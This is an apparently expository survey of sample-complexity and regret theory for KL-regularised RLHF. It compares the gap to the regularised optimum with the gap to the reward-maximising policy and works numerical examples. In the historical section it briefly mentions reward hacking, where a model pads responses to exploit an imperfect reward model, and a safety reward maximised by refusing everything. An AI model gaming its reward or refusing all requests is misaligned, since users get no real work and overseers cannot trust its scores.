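# Regret and sample complexity in KL-regularised RLHF: two measures of loss and what each guarantee says

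## RLHF as a choice among responses with a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually start with a model they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. People judge that model's responses, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a numerical score. They then train the language model further to produce responses that score well, almost always with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, includes this penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as typical, on the grounds that a model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

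Theorists have tried to work out how many judgements the procedure needs before the trained model comes close to the best possible one. The answer depends largely on whether the best model is the one whose responses earn the highest reward or the one that best balances reward against penalty. The known bounds for these two targets differ a good deal, and a bound for one does not give a bound for the other.

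### The bandit model

Most of this theory treats RLHF as a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner picks one option at a time and sees feedback only on the option it picked. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees information that bears on which option is good. In RLHF, that information is a prompt x, drawn from a fixed distribution, and the option is a complete response y.

A policy π assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y, so a language model is a policy. The true reward r(x, y) is the average quality that people would assign to y as an answer to x. The learner has no direct access to r, which papers often scale to lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model that training starts from, and the penalty keeps the learned policy close to it.

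The bandit model treats a whole response as one action, although a language model writes it token by token. It also assumes that nothing that happens on one prompt affects the next. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, defend this model by pointing to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked responses based on the current prompt alone. Longer interactions need a multi-step model called a Markov decision process. Zhu and colleagues also analyse this model, which includes the bandit as its one-step case.

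### Ratings, comparisons and the reward fit

People can give feedback as a rating or as a comparison. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives NVIDIA's HelpSteer project as an example of ratings. Its labellers scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the theory, a rating equals the true reward plus random noise. The learner estimates the reward function r by least squares, which means it picks the candidate reward function with the smallest total squared error on the ratings.

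Comparisons need one more assumption, a rule that links rewards to choices. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Under it, a person who sees responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x prefers the first with probability

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. So if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst response still beats the best in at least 27% of comparisons, and a single comparison is weak evidence of which response is better.

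To fit a reward function to comparisons, the learner uses maximum likelihood: it picks the candidate r̂ under which the observed choices were most probable. That amounts to minimising

− Σ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

over the dataset, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost.

Only differences in reward enter this formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, however many are collected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt, and show that such a shift also leaves the solution of the penalised problem unchanged. The missing level does not affect how policies rank, since the shift changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Estimating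 the reward still requires a convention to fix the level. Zhu and colleagues restrict the parameters of their linear reward to sum to zero, while *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescales the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. Unlike shifting the mean, rescaling the variance can change the solution, because halving all the rewards while keeping the penalty fixed has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

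Comparisons also lose precision when one response is far better than the other. A response that wins 99.9% of the time and one that wins 99.99% are hard to tell apart in a modest sample, though under Bradley–Terry their leads in reward differ by more than 2. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) describes this with a constant κ that grows like e^(2S) when rewards range from −S to S. At S = 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Many bounds for comparison feedback include an exponential factor like this, which is not needed in bounds for ratings.

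Some papers model the choice probabilities directly, without a reward function. This allows cycles in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses both Bradley–Terry and this model, in which the target is the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

### The KL penalty

The penalty measures departure from the reference policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x,

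KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each response, averaged over responses with π's probabilities as weights.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A policy that gives each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. A policy that always gives B has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.609. The order of the arguments matters. With the reference policy first, the divergence is 0.193 for the half-and-half policy and infinite for the policy that always gives B, because that policy never gives A. RLHF puts the learned policy first, so the divergence is infinite only if the learned policy gives a response that the reference policy never would.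 Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that π_ref gives every response positive probability.

The penalised objective is then

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where the averages run over prompts and over the responses that π gives. The penalty weight β is the price of one unit of divergence. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and as β shrinks the reward counts for more. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default in their experiments and 0.5 for one summarisation task. In actual training the learned r̂ has to stand in for r.

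Notation varies between papers. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues write the penalty weight as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) use η for the penalty weight itself and β for the multiplier on an uncertainty term.

### The policy that solves the penalised problem

A short calculation gives the exact solution. Fix a prompt and write r as β · log exp(r/β). The objective for that prompt becomes

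E_π[ r − β · log(π/π_ref) ] = β · E_π[ log( π_ref · exp(r/β) / π ) ].

The quantity π_ref · exp(r/β) is positive for every response, but over all responses it adds up to some number Z(x) that is generally not 1. Dividing by Z(x) turns it into a proper probability distribution:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Putting Z · π*_β back in place of π_ref · exp(r/β) gives

E_π[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β).

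The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The regularised optimum, π*_β, is therefore the only policy that maximises the objective, and its penalised value is β · log Z. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation. It holds for any reward function, so replacing r with r̂ in the formula gives the policy that a learner would compute from its estimate.

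To continue the example, let A have reward 0 and B reward 1, and set β = 0.5. The weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 · e² = 1.478 for B, so the regularised optimum gives B a probability of 1.478/2.278, or 0.649.

| Policy | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from reference | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Half and half | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.388 |
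| Regularised optimum | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Always B | 1 | 1 | 1.609 | 0.195 |

The policy with the highest reward has the lowest penalised value in the table, slightly below that of the untrained reference policy. At β = 0.1, the disagreement between reward and penalised value almost vanishes, because the regularised optimum gives response B 99.98% of the time. The optimum is still random, because every response that the reference policy can give keeps some probability.

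Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Practitioners instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The theory mostly avoids this difficulty by assumption. Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both assume an oracle that returns the exact regularised optimum for whatever reward function the learner supplies. The remaining problem is statistical. Because the data are finite, r̂ differs from r, and the question is how much loss this error causes.

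### Offline and online learning

In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset of n labelled examples and must produce a policy without collecting more. The responses usually come from the reference policy, so the dataset contains few that this policy is unlikely to give.

In online learning, the data grow as the policy changes. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy draws a response (or two, for a comparison), a person gives feedback, and the learner updates the policy. The total loss after T rounds is the sum of the shortfalls of every policy used, because poor responses during learning also count. When the feedback is a comparison, papers differ over whose shortfall to count. Ben Yahmed and colleagues average over both responses. Xiong and colleagues count only the first policy's shortfall, which leaves the second policy free to choose informative responses.

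Companies work somewhere between the two protocols. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who collect new comparisons every week, and report that Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons for Llama 2 and kept using them throughout. The penalised objective is mathematically the same in either protocol, and papers such as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) prove results for both.

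### What a guarantee contains

Feedback is random, and an unlucky dataset can mislead any method. Guarantees therefore hold with high probability, meaning at least 1 − δ for a small δ that the reader may choose. The sample complexity of a method is the number of labelled examples it needs to bring its shortfall below ε with that probability. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, survey such guarantees for learning from comparisons and point out that the bound guarantees nothing in the unlucky cases.

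Nearly all the results also assume realisability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the class of candidates the learner searches. If the class contains N functions, the bounds depend on N only through its logarithm. A wrong candidate can fit the data well by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. With N candidates these chances at worst add up, so a number of examples proportional to log(N/δ) is enough to keep the total below δ. A class of 10⁶ functions contributes log(10⁶), about 13.8, and a class of 10¹² contributes only twice that. For infinite classes, Zhao and colleagues replace N with the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a set tolerance of one of them. When the reward is a linear function of d known features, as in Zhu and colleagues' work, d replaces log N.

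Realisability is a strong assumption because it excludes reward models that cannot represent what people want. The Bradley–Terry assumption also excludes people whose choices follow no consistent reward. The bounds do not cover these cases, and more data would not fix either problem.

### How the theory came to have two criteria

Learning from comparisons is older than RLHF for language models. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the dueling bandit that Yue and co-authors had studied in 2009. A player chooses a pair of options and learns only which did better. The player's loss depends on how far each option falls short of the single best one. This problem has no reference policy and no KL penalty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao apply the same standard to RLHF. They fit a reward function to comparisons, take the policy that always gives the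 response with the highest estimated reward, and measure how much less true reward it earns than the best policy.

Xiong and colleagues changed the criterion later in 2023. They argued that a policy that only maximises reward is typically deterministic, whereas developers want a generative model to keep its diversity and fidelity. Their example is a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. They also pointed to reward hacking, in which a model pads its responses with pleasing but irrelevant words because an imperfect reward model scores them highly. So they included the KL penalty in the score and judged a learned policy by J(π). Zhao and colleagues agreed a year later, and criticised the earlier theory for departing from practice by choosing policies on reward alone.

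The concern about reward hacking does not quite justify counting the penalty in the score. If the penalty is there only because r̂ is unreliable, one could keep it in training and still judge the result by true reward. The wish for diversity is a better reason to count it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues still used the older criterion in September 2026, scoring their algorithm by reward alone.

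## Two ways to measure the loss: against the regularised optimum and against the highest reward

Theorists score a learned policy by how far it falls short of the best one. Let V(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] be a policy's expected reward, so that the penalised value J(π) is V(π) minus the KL penalty. The regularised optimum π*_β maximises J. The reward maximiser π_max maximises V, by always giving a response with the highest true reward. The two losses are

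regularised gap of π = J(π*_β) − J(π),

reward gap of π = V(π_max) − V(π).

Neither measure can be negative, because each compares a policy with the best policy on the same score. Both are in units of reward and depend on the true reward r, which is hidden from the learner. A developer therefore cannot compute either measure, although theorems can bound both.

The two formulas differ in the comparison policy and in whether they include the KL penalty. Some papers change only one of these, which gives other losses with different properties.

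### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy, which is the starting model, produces them with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

At β = 0.2, the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) are 0.9 for A, 0.099 · e^2.5 = 1.206 for B and 0.001 · e^5 = 0.148 for C. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.254, gives the regularised optimum, which has probabilities 0.399, 0.535 and 0.066. Its expected reward is 0.5 · 0.535 + 0.066 = 0.333, and its penalised value is β · log Z = 0.163. The reward maximiser always gives C. Its reward is 1 and its penalty is 0.2 · log 1000 = 1.382, so its penalised value is −0.382. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.0505 and no penalty.

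| β | Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Penalised value | Regularised gap | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Reference policy | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.112 | 0.9495 |
| 0.2 | Regularised optimum | 0.399, 0.535, 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | Reward maximiser | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.382 | 0.544 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Reference policy | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.312 | 0.9495 |
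| 0.1 | Regularised optimum | 0.024, 0.391, 0.586 | 0.781 | 0.363 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | Reward maximiser | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.054 | 0 |

As in the earlier two-response example, the reference policy beats the reward maximiser on penalised value at β = 0.2. Its regularised gap is about a fifth as large, although it earns a twentieth of the reward. At β = 0.1 the reward maximiser has the higher penalised value, and the two policies tie at β = 0.9495 / log 1000, or about 0.137.

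Both halves of the table use the same reference policy, reward maximiser and rewards, and differ only in β, the weight on the KL penalty. A regularised gap of 0.1 therefore means little unless we know β and the reference policy, whereas the reward gap of a given policy depends on neither.

Even a learner that had the true reward r and solved the penalised problem exactly would have the reward gap of the regularised optimum, which is 0.667 at β = 0.2. The gap therefore does not come from estimation error, and only a smaller β, or a reference policy that gives good responses more often, would reduce it.

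A very large β makes the regularised gap easy to close. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy's regularised gap is at most 1/(8β), by Hoeffding's lemma. At β = 12.5, the reference policy is therefore within 0.01 of the regularised optimum without any labelled responses. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a counterpart for multi-step problems and observes that learning needs no data when regularisation is very strong.

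### The regularised gap as a KL divergence

The regularised gap has a second form, which most proofs about it use. The calculation that produced the regularised optimum also showed that the penalised value of any policy π on a prompt x is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β), and that the optimum itself attains β · log Z(x). The difference between the two is β · KL(π ‖ π*_β), and averaging it over prompts gives

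J(π*_β) − J(π) = β · E_x[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*_β(·|x) ) ].

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) derives the identity this way. Liu credits it to papers from 2017 and 2020 and states it for multi-step problems, where the divergence is between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. The reward and the reference policy enter the right-hand side only through π*_β.

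The reward maximiser puts all its probability on C, while the regularised optimum at β = 0.2 gives C a probability of 0.0658. The maximiser's divergence from the optimum is therefore log(1/0.0658) = 2.721, and multiplying by β = 0.2 gives 0.544, which matches the table.

Since a KL divergence is zero only between equal distributions, the regularised gap is zero only if the learned policy matches π*_β in full, on essentially every prompt. Earning the same reward is not enough. A policy that gives A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time has an expected reward of 0.333, like the regularised optimum at β = 0.2. Its regularised gap is nevertheless 0.177, larger than the reference policy's, because it gives C five times too often and never gives B. (With only two responses of unequal reward, this could not happen, because the expected reward would fix the probabilities.)

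The divergence also makes the regularised gap much smaller for a policy that misses a rare, excellent response than for one that relies on it. Removing C from the regularised optimum at β = 0.2 and scaling up the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 gives a policy that can never produce the best response, yet its regularised gap is only 0.2 · log(1/0.934) = 0.014. A policy that always gives C has a gap forty times as large.

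The regularised gap is infinite if π sometimes gives a response that π_ref never gives, because the divergence is then infinite. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that this can happen even if π differs from the regularised optimum only by placing a tiny probability on such a response. They exclude the case by assuming a bound on the ratio of π to π_ref for every candidate policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* instead considers only policies that can give exactly the same responses as π_ref. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that the problem never arises for a policy computed from the formula π_ref · exp(r̂/β) with a bounded estimate r̂, since any response with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero.

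Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so the divergence is finite but can be very large. If π_ref gives a response with probability 10⁻³⁰, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of 13.8 at β = 0.2, when the highest possible reward is 1. The reward gap doesn't include this penalty, so a policy gets full credit for an excellent response that π_ref would almost never produce.

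The identity also means that a regularised gap of ε equals an average divergence of ε/β from the optimum. The same target therefore allows a larger divergence when β is smaller. For example, a target of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.05 at β = 0.2 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. However, a smaller β also moves the optimum further from the reference and makes its probabilities more sensitive to errors in the estimated reward.

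### Adding up the gaps over T rounds

In online learning, the learner uses policies π₁, …, π_T in turn. The two cumulative losses are

regularised regret = Σ_t [ J(π*_β) − J(π_t) ],

reward regret = Σ_t [ V(π_max) − V(π_t) ],

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. Each term averages over prompts and responses, so a lucky or unlucky draw in one round does not count. Only the choice of policy does. By the identity, regularised regret is also β times the sum of the divergences of π₁, …, π_T from π*_β.

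In the example with β = 0.2, using the regularised optimum π*_β for 1,000 rounds gives a regularised regret of 0 and a reward regret of 667. Using the reward maximiser gives a regularised regret of 544 and a reward regret of 0. The reward regret of a learner that settles on π*_β grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, however quickly it learned. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that an algorithm whose regularised regret grows only logarithmically might not be optimal for ordinary regret.

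Dividing regret by T gives the average gap of the policies used. A learner that stops after T rounds and picks one of its past policies at random has this expected gap, so a regret bound also gives a sample complexity bound. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a conversion of this sort to compare their regret bound with earlier results. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds a regret of √T gives an average gap of 0.01, and a regret of log T gives an average gap of about 0.0009.

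Papers on comparison feedback differ over which policies' gaps count towards regret, and the choice can change how fast regret grows. The online algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* draws one response from the learned policy and the other from the reference policy, but its regret includes only the learned policy's gap. Including the reference policy's gap would add 0.112 per round in the example, so total regret would grow in proportion to T. The logarithmic bound therefore covers only the quality of the learned policy, although labellers also read responses from the reference policy.

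### Losses that resemble these two

Several papers take the regularised optimum as the comparison policy but count only reward:

V(π*_β) − V(π).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this loss in *Provably Robust DPO*. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO) when some preference labels are randomly flipped. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They define the optimal policy by the penalised objective, then measure how much more reward it earns than the learned policy. Misra and colleagues define the same quantity in an appendix because, they argue, developers often want to do as well as the regularised policy but care only about performance without the penalty.

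This loss can be negative, because π*_β does not maximise V. In the example at β = 0.2, it is 0.283 for the reference policy, 0 for the regularised optimum and −0.667 for the reward maximiser. A loss of zero therefore does not identify the best policy, or even a unique one, since the mixture of A and C described above also scores almost exactly zero. An upper bound on this loss still guarantees that the learned policy earns nearly as much reward as π*_β, or more. It does not bound the reward gap, which is larger by V(π_max) − V(π*_β). That difference is 0.667 in the example, and more data does not reduce it. Chowdhury and colleagues call their loss standard and cite Zhu and colleagues among others, but Zhu and colleagues compare with the policy of highest reward.

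In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) bound V(π_c) − V(π), where π_c can be any comparison policy. This difference is the reward gap when π_c is π_max, and the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues use when π_c is π*_β. When π_c is π_ref, the difference is negative if training has raised the expected reward.

Leaving open which policy to compare against is useful because some policies are much harder to match than others. In the example, 1,000 comparisons contain 2,000 responses, of which about two are C. A learner with that dataset has little chance of matching a policy that always gives C, but it may well match one that always gives B. Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to both policies at once and is weaker for the one that the data cover poorly.

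The comparison policy can also vary when the loss includes the penalty. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) bounds the gap in penalised value, J(π_c) − J(π), for any π_c that gives only responses the reference can give, provided that β times its divergence from the reference stays below a limit B. No policy has a higher penalised value than π*_β, so if π*_β meets these conditions, the bound also covers the regularised gap. π*_β meets them easily because its penalty cannot exceed the range of the rewards; otherwise the reference policy would have a higher penalised value. In the example at β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.171 for π*_β and 1.382 for the reward maximiser, so with a limit of 1 the bound applies to π*_β but not to the reward maximiser.

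When no single reward explains people's choices, neither V nor J exists. For this case, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses a game between the learned policy and an opponent. The policy's value is the probability that its response wins, minus its own KL penalty, plus the opponent's. At equilibrium both sides play the same policy, so their penalties cancel and the value is one half. The loss of a learned policy is one half minus its value against the opponent that does best against it. This loss is the equivalent of the regularised gap for general preferences, since it still includes the KL penalties.

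### How to tell which loss a paper bounds

Readers can usually tell which loss a paper measures from its definition of "suboptimality" or "regret", by checking whether the value includes the KL term and which policy π* denotes.

| Comparison policy | Value counts | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimum | Reward minus penalty | Regularised gap | Ji and colleagues |
| Highest-reward policy | Reward only | Reward gap | Zhu and colleagues |
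| Regularised optimum | Reward only | Can be negative | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Any chosen policy | Reward only | Depends on the choice; can be negative | Huang and colleagues |
| Any policy within a penalty limit | Reward minus penalty | At most the regularised gap | *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* |

A paper's symbols are a poor guide to which loss it measures. Ji and colleagues write J for the penalised value, while Huang and colleagues write J for expected reward and add a subscript and a superscript for the penalised value. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call the penalised value Q, which in reinforcement learning usually denotes the action-value function. Misra and colleagues work with costs, so they add the penalty where others subtract it, and their gap is the learned policy's value minus the optimum's.

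Some papers analyse training with a KL penalty but measure loss by reward alone. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) does this, defining its suboptimality gap as a difference in expected reward. Ji and colleagues describe an older group of papers that did the same, and they attribute the slower rates in those papers to that choice of measure.

The same caution applies when a paper compares its rate with earlier ones. The introduction to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compares logarithmic regret with the classical lower bound of order √T. The logarithmic result is for regularised regret and the classical bound is for reward regret, so the new result does not beat the classical bound.

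Papers also differ in which policy they score. Kang bounds the reward gap of a deterministic policy that always gives the response the fitted reward ranks highest, whereas RLHF trains a randomised policy. A paper's experiments may also use a different loss from its theorems. Misra and colleagues prove bounds on the regularised gap, but in their experiments they measure how much users had to edit the model's drafts, with no penalty for moving away from the reference.

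## Why the gap to the regularised optimum closes faster

With n labelled responses, a typical error in the estimated reward r̂ is of order 1/√n. The KL penalty leaves this rate unchanged, but it makes the regularised gap proportional to the square of the error once errors are small compared with the penalty weight β. The gap then shrinks like 1/n, so the number of labels needed to bring it below ε grows like 1/ε, the fast rate. Early papers on penalised RLHF proved only the slow rate, 1/ε², because they bounded the gap by the size of the error rather than its square.

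### The older, linear bound

Write u(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) for the error in the estimated reward. Let π̂ be the policy that the learner computes from r̂, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), and let Ĵ be the penalised value with r̂ in place of r. For every policy, J(π) = Ĵ(π) − E_π[u]. Writing π* for π*_β in the subscripts,

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[u] − E_π*[u] + ( Ĵ(π*_β) − Ĵ(π̂) ).

The bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Xiong and colleagues, among others, use this fact in an argument reviewed by Zhao and colleagues (2024). The argument drops the bracket and bounds each of the other two terms by the average size of the error under that term's policy. If no policy gives any response more than C times as often as π_ref does, both averages are at most C times the average under π_ref. Least squares keeps the mean squared error under π_ref to order 1/n. The gap is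 therefore at most of order C/√n, and reducing it to ε takes about C²/ε² labels.

This argument uses the penalty only as part of the objective that π̂ maximises. The same steps work for a policy that maximises r̂ without a penalty, and they give the same rate for the reward gap.

The earlier two-response example shows how loose the linear bound is. Response A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, the reference policy gives B with probability 0.2, and at β = 0.5 the regularised optimum gives B with probability 0.649. If the learner overestimates B's reward by 0.1, its policy gives B with probability 0.693, and the true regularised gap is 0.0022. The linear bound is the average size of the error under the optimum, 0.065, plus the average under the learned policy, 0.069. The total is 0.134, about sixty times the true gap.

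Dropping the bracket accounts for little of the slack. The bracket equals −β · KL(π*_β ‖ π̂), by the identity that expresses a regularised gap as a divergence. Here that is −0.0022, so leaving it out only doubles the answer. Most of the slack comes from bounding the two expectations separately. They have opposite signs and the two policies are nearly the same, so the terms almost cancel, leaving 0.0693 − 0.0649 = 0.0044. This remainder is the error multiplied by the difference between the policies, and that difference is roughly proportional to the error.

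### The quadratic bound

Zhao and colleagues exploit this cancellation. Consider the rewards that lie between the true one and the estimate,

f = (1 − γ) · r + γ · r̂, for γ between 0 and 1,

and let π_f be the regularised optimum for f. At γ = 0 this policy is π*_β and the gap is zero. As γ rises to 1, the policy moves to π̂ and the gap grows. It grows slowly at first, because π*_β is where J reaches its maximum, and near the maximum of a smooth function a small step changes the value only to second order. Differentiating with the explicit formula for π_f shows that the gap grows at the rate (γ/β) · E_x[ Var_{π_f}(u) ], where the variance is over responses to one prompt. The mean value theorem then gives, for some γ between 0 and 1,

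J(π*_β) − J(π̂) = (γ/β) · E_x[ Var_{π_f}(u) ] ≤ (1/β) · E_x E_{π_f}[ u² ].

The equality in Zhao and colleagues' lemma is missing the factor γ, which the proof in their appendix keeps. The upper bound holds with or without it. When the errors are small, π_f hardly changes along the path, so adding up the growth gives a gap of about Var(u)/(2β).

| Overestimate of B's reward | Learned probability of B | Regularised gap | Linear bound | Quadratic bound |
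|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.671 | 0.0006 | 0.066 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.0022 | 0.134 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.113 | 1.58 | 1.86 |

The quadratic bound depends on the unknown γ, so the table gives the bound's largest possible value. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the true gap by nearly four but the linear bound by only two. When the error is 1, twice β, the quadratic bound is larger than the linear bound and so is of no use.

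Because the equality contains a variance, a reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not add to the gap. Learning from comparisons requires this property, since the level of the reward cannot be determined from them. For comparison data, Zhao and colleagues therefore measure reward errors only up to a shift that can differ between prompts.

### Which responses the squared error is averaged over

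A dataset drawn from π_ref makes the squared error small on average under π_ref, but the quadratic bound averages this error under π_f. Compared with π_ref, π_f more often produces high-reward responses and any response whose reward the learner has overestimated.

In the example with three responses at β = 0.2, C has reward 1, reference probability 0.001 and probability 0.066 under the regularised optimum. A learner could plausibly have the other two rewards right and be wrong about C's by 0.5, since only one reference response in a thousand is C. The mean squared error under π_ref is 0.001 · 0.25 = 0.00025 for an error in either direction. If the learner underestimates C's reward, its policy almost stops giving C and the regularised gap is 0.010. If it overestimates the reward, its policy gives C 46% of the time and the gap is 0.121. Two estimates that fit the reference data equally well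 can thus have gaps that differ by a factor of more than twelve.

To use the quadratic bound, an analysis has to show that the data determine the rewards of the responses that π_f gives. Nobody can sample from π_f, because it depends on the true reward. Zhao and colleagues get round this by first collecting enough data for r̂ to be within β of r on every response. At that point π_f gives no response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the policy fitted to those data, so a second batch drawn from the fitted policy controls the error under π_f as well. The total number of labels, for rewards on a fixed scale, is of order

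max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log N,

where N is the size of the reward class and D² is a coverage coefficient, which measures how far an error can exceed its average under π_ref. The D²/β² term pays for the initial accuracy and does not depend on ε. So the fast rate sets in only when ε is below about β/D², which can be far below β. The abstract of the version that Zhao and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 accordingly claims it when ε is "sufficiently small".

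The same formula holds for comparisons with an extra factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is usual under the Bradley–Terry model.

### A lower bound with two regimes

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can escape the dependence on β. For any ε below 1/256 and any β below 1/4, and for any algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs at least order

min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

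labels to bring the regularised gap below ε. The theorem holds for ratings and for comparisons, and the hard problem has a coverage coefficient of order N at most. Here N is strictly the covering number of the reward class at scale ε.

The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each. For ratings, one response to each prompt has reward 1/2 + c and the other has reward 1/2, and each rating is 1 with probability equal to the response's reward and 0 otherwise. Ratings for one prompt give the learner no information about the others. It takes about 1/c² ratings to tell which of two responses is better by c, so the learner needs about M/c² ratings for all M prompts. The proof then chooses c so that guessing gives an average loss of at least several times ε. If ε is below β/64, it sets c = 8 · √(βε), and the number of ratings needed is of order M/(βε). Otherwise it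 sets c = 64ε, and the number is of order M/ε². The calculation requires c to be below 1/4, which the limits on ε and β ensure in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues set N equal to M at the end of the proof. But with a free choice at each of M prompts, the class contains N = 2^M reward functions, so log N, rather than N, is proportional to M. The theorem is still stated correctly, and the hard problem's coverage coefficient is only M, well within the limit the theorem allows.

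The bound switches from the slow rate to the fast rate when ε falls below β. With β = 0.1 and ignoring constants and log N, a gap of 0.1 takes 100 labels at either rate. A gap of 0.01 takes 1,000 labels at the fast rate and 10,000 at the slow rate, and a gap of 0.001 takes 10,000 and 1,000,000. If the target ε is larger than β, the required number of labels is the same as without the penalty. Making β tiny to approximate the reward maximiser therefore loses the fast rate.

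### Both regimes from one prompt

A single-prompt example shows where the two regimes come from. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the data don't settle whether the first response is better by Δ or the second is. The regularised optimum gives the first response with probability σ(Δ/β) under the first hypothesis and σ(−Δ/β) under the second, where σ is the logistic function. The learner must choose one probability q of giving the first response. Its regularised gap is β times the KL divergence between its policy and the optimum under the true hypothesis.

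Liu adds up the losses under the two hypotheses. The sum is a convex function of q and does not change when q becomes 1 − q, so it is smallest at q = 1/2. No learner can therefore do better than splitting its probability evenly, and the sum of its two losses is at least

−β · log( 4 · σ(Δ/β) · σ(−Δ/β) ) = 2β · log cosh( Δ/(2β) ).

The function log cosh(v) is close to v²/2 for small v and to v − log 2 for large v. The sum is about Δ²/(4β) when Δ is much smaller than β, and about Δ when Δ is much larger than β. A learner without a penalty would also lose Δ in total, half under each hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues use the same function in a different form in their proof and approximate it separately in each regime.

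| β | Sum of losses, Δ = 0.1 | Sum of losses, Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.00025 |
| 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.0024 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.0086 |

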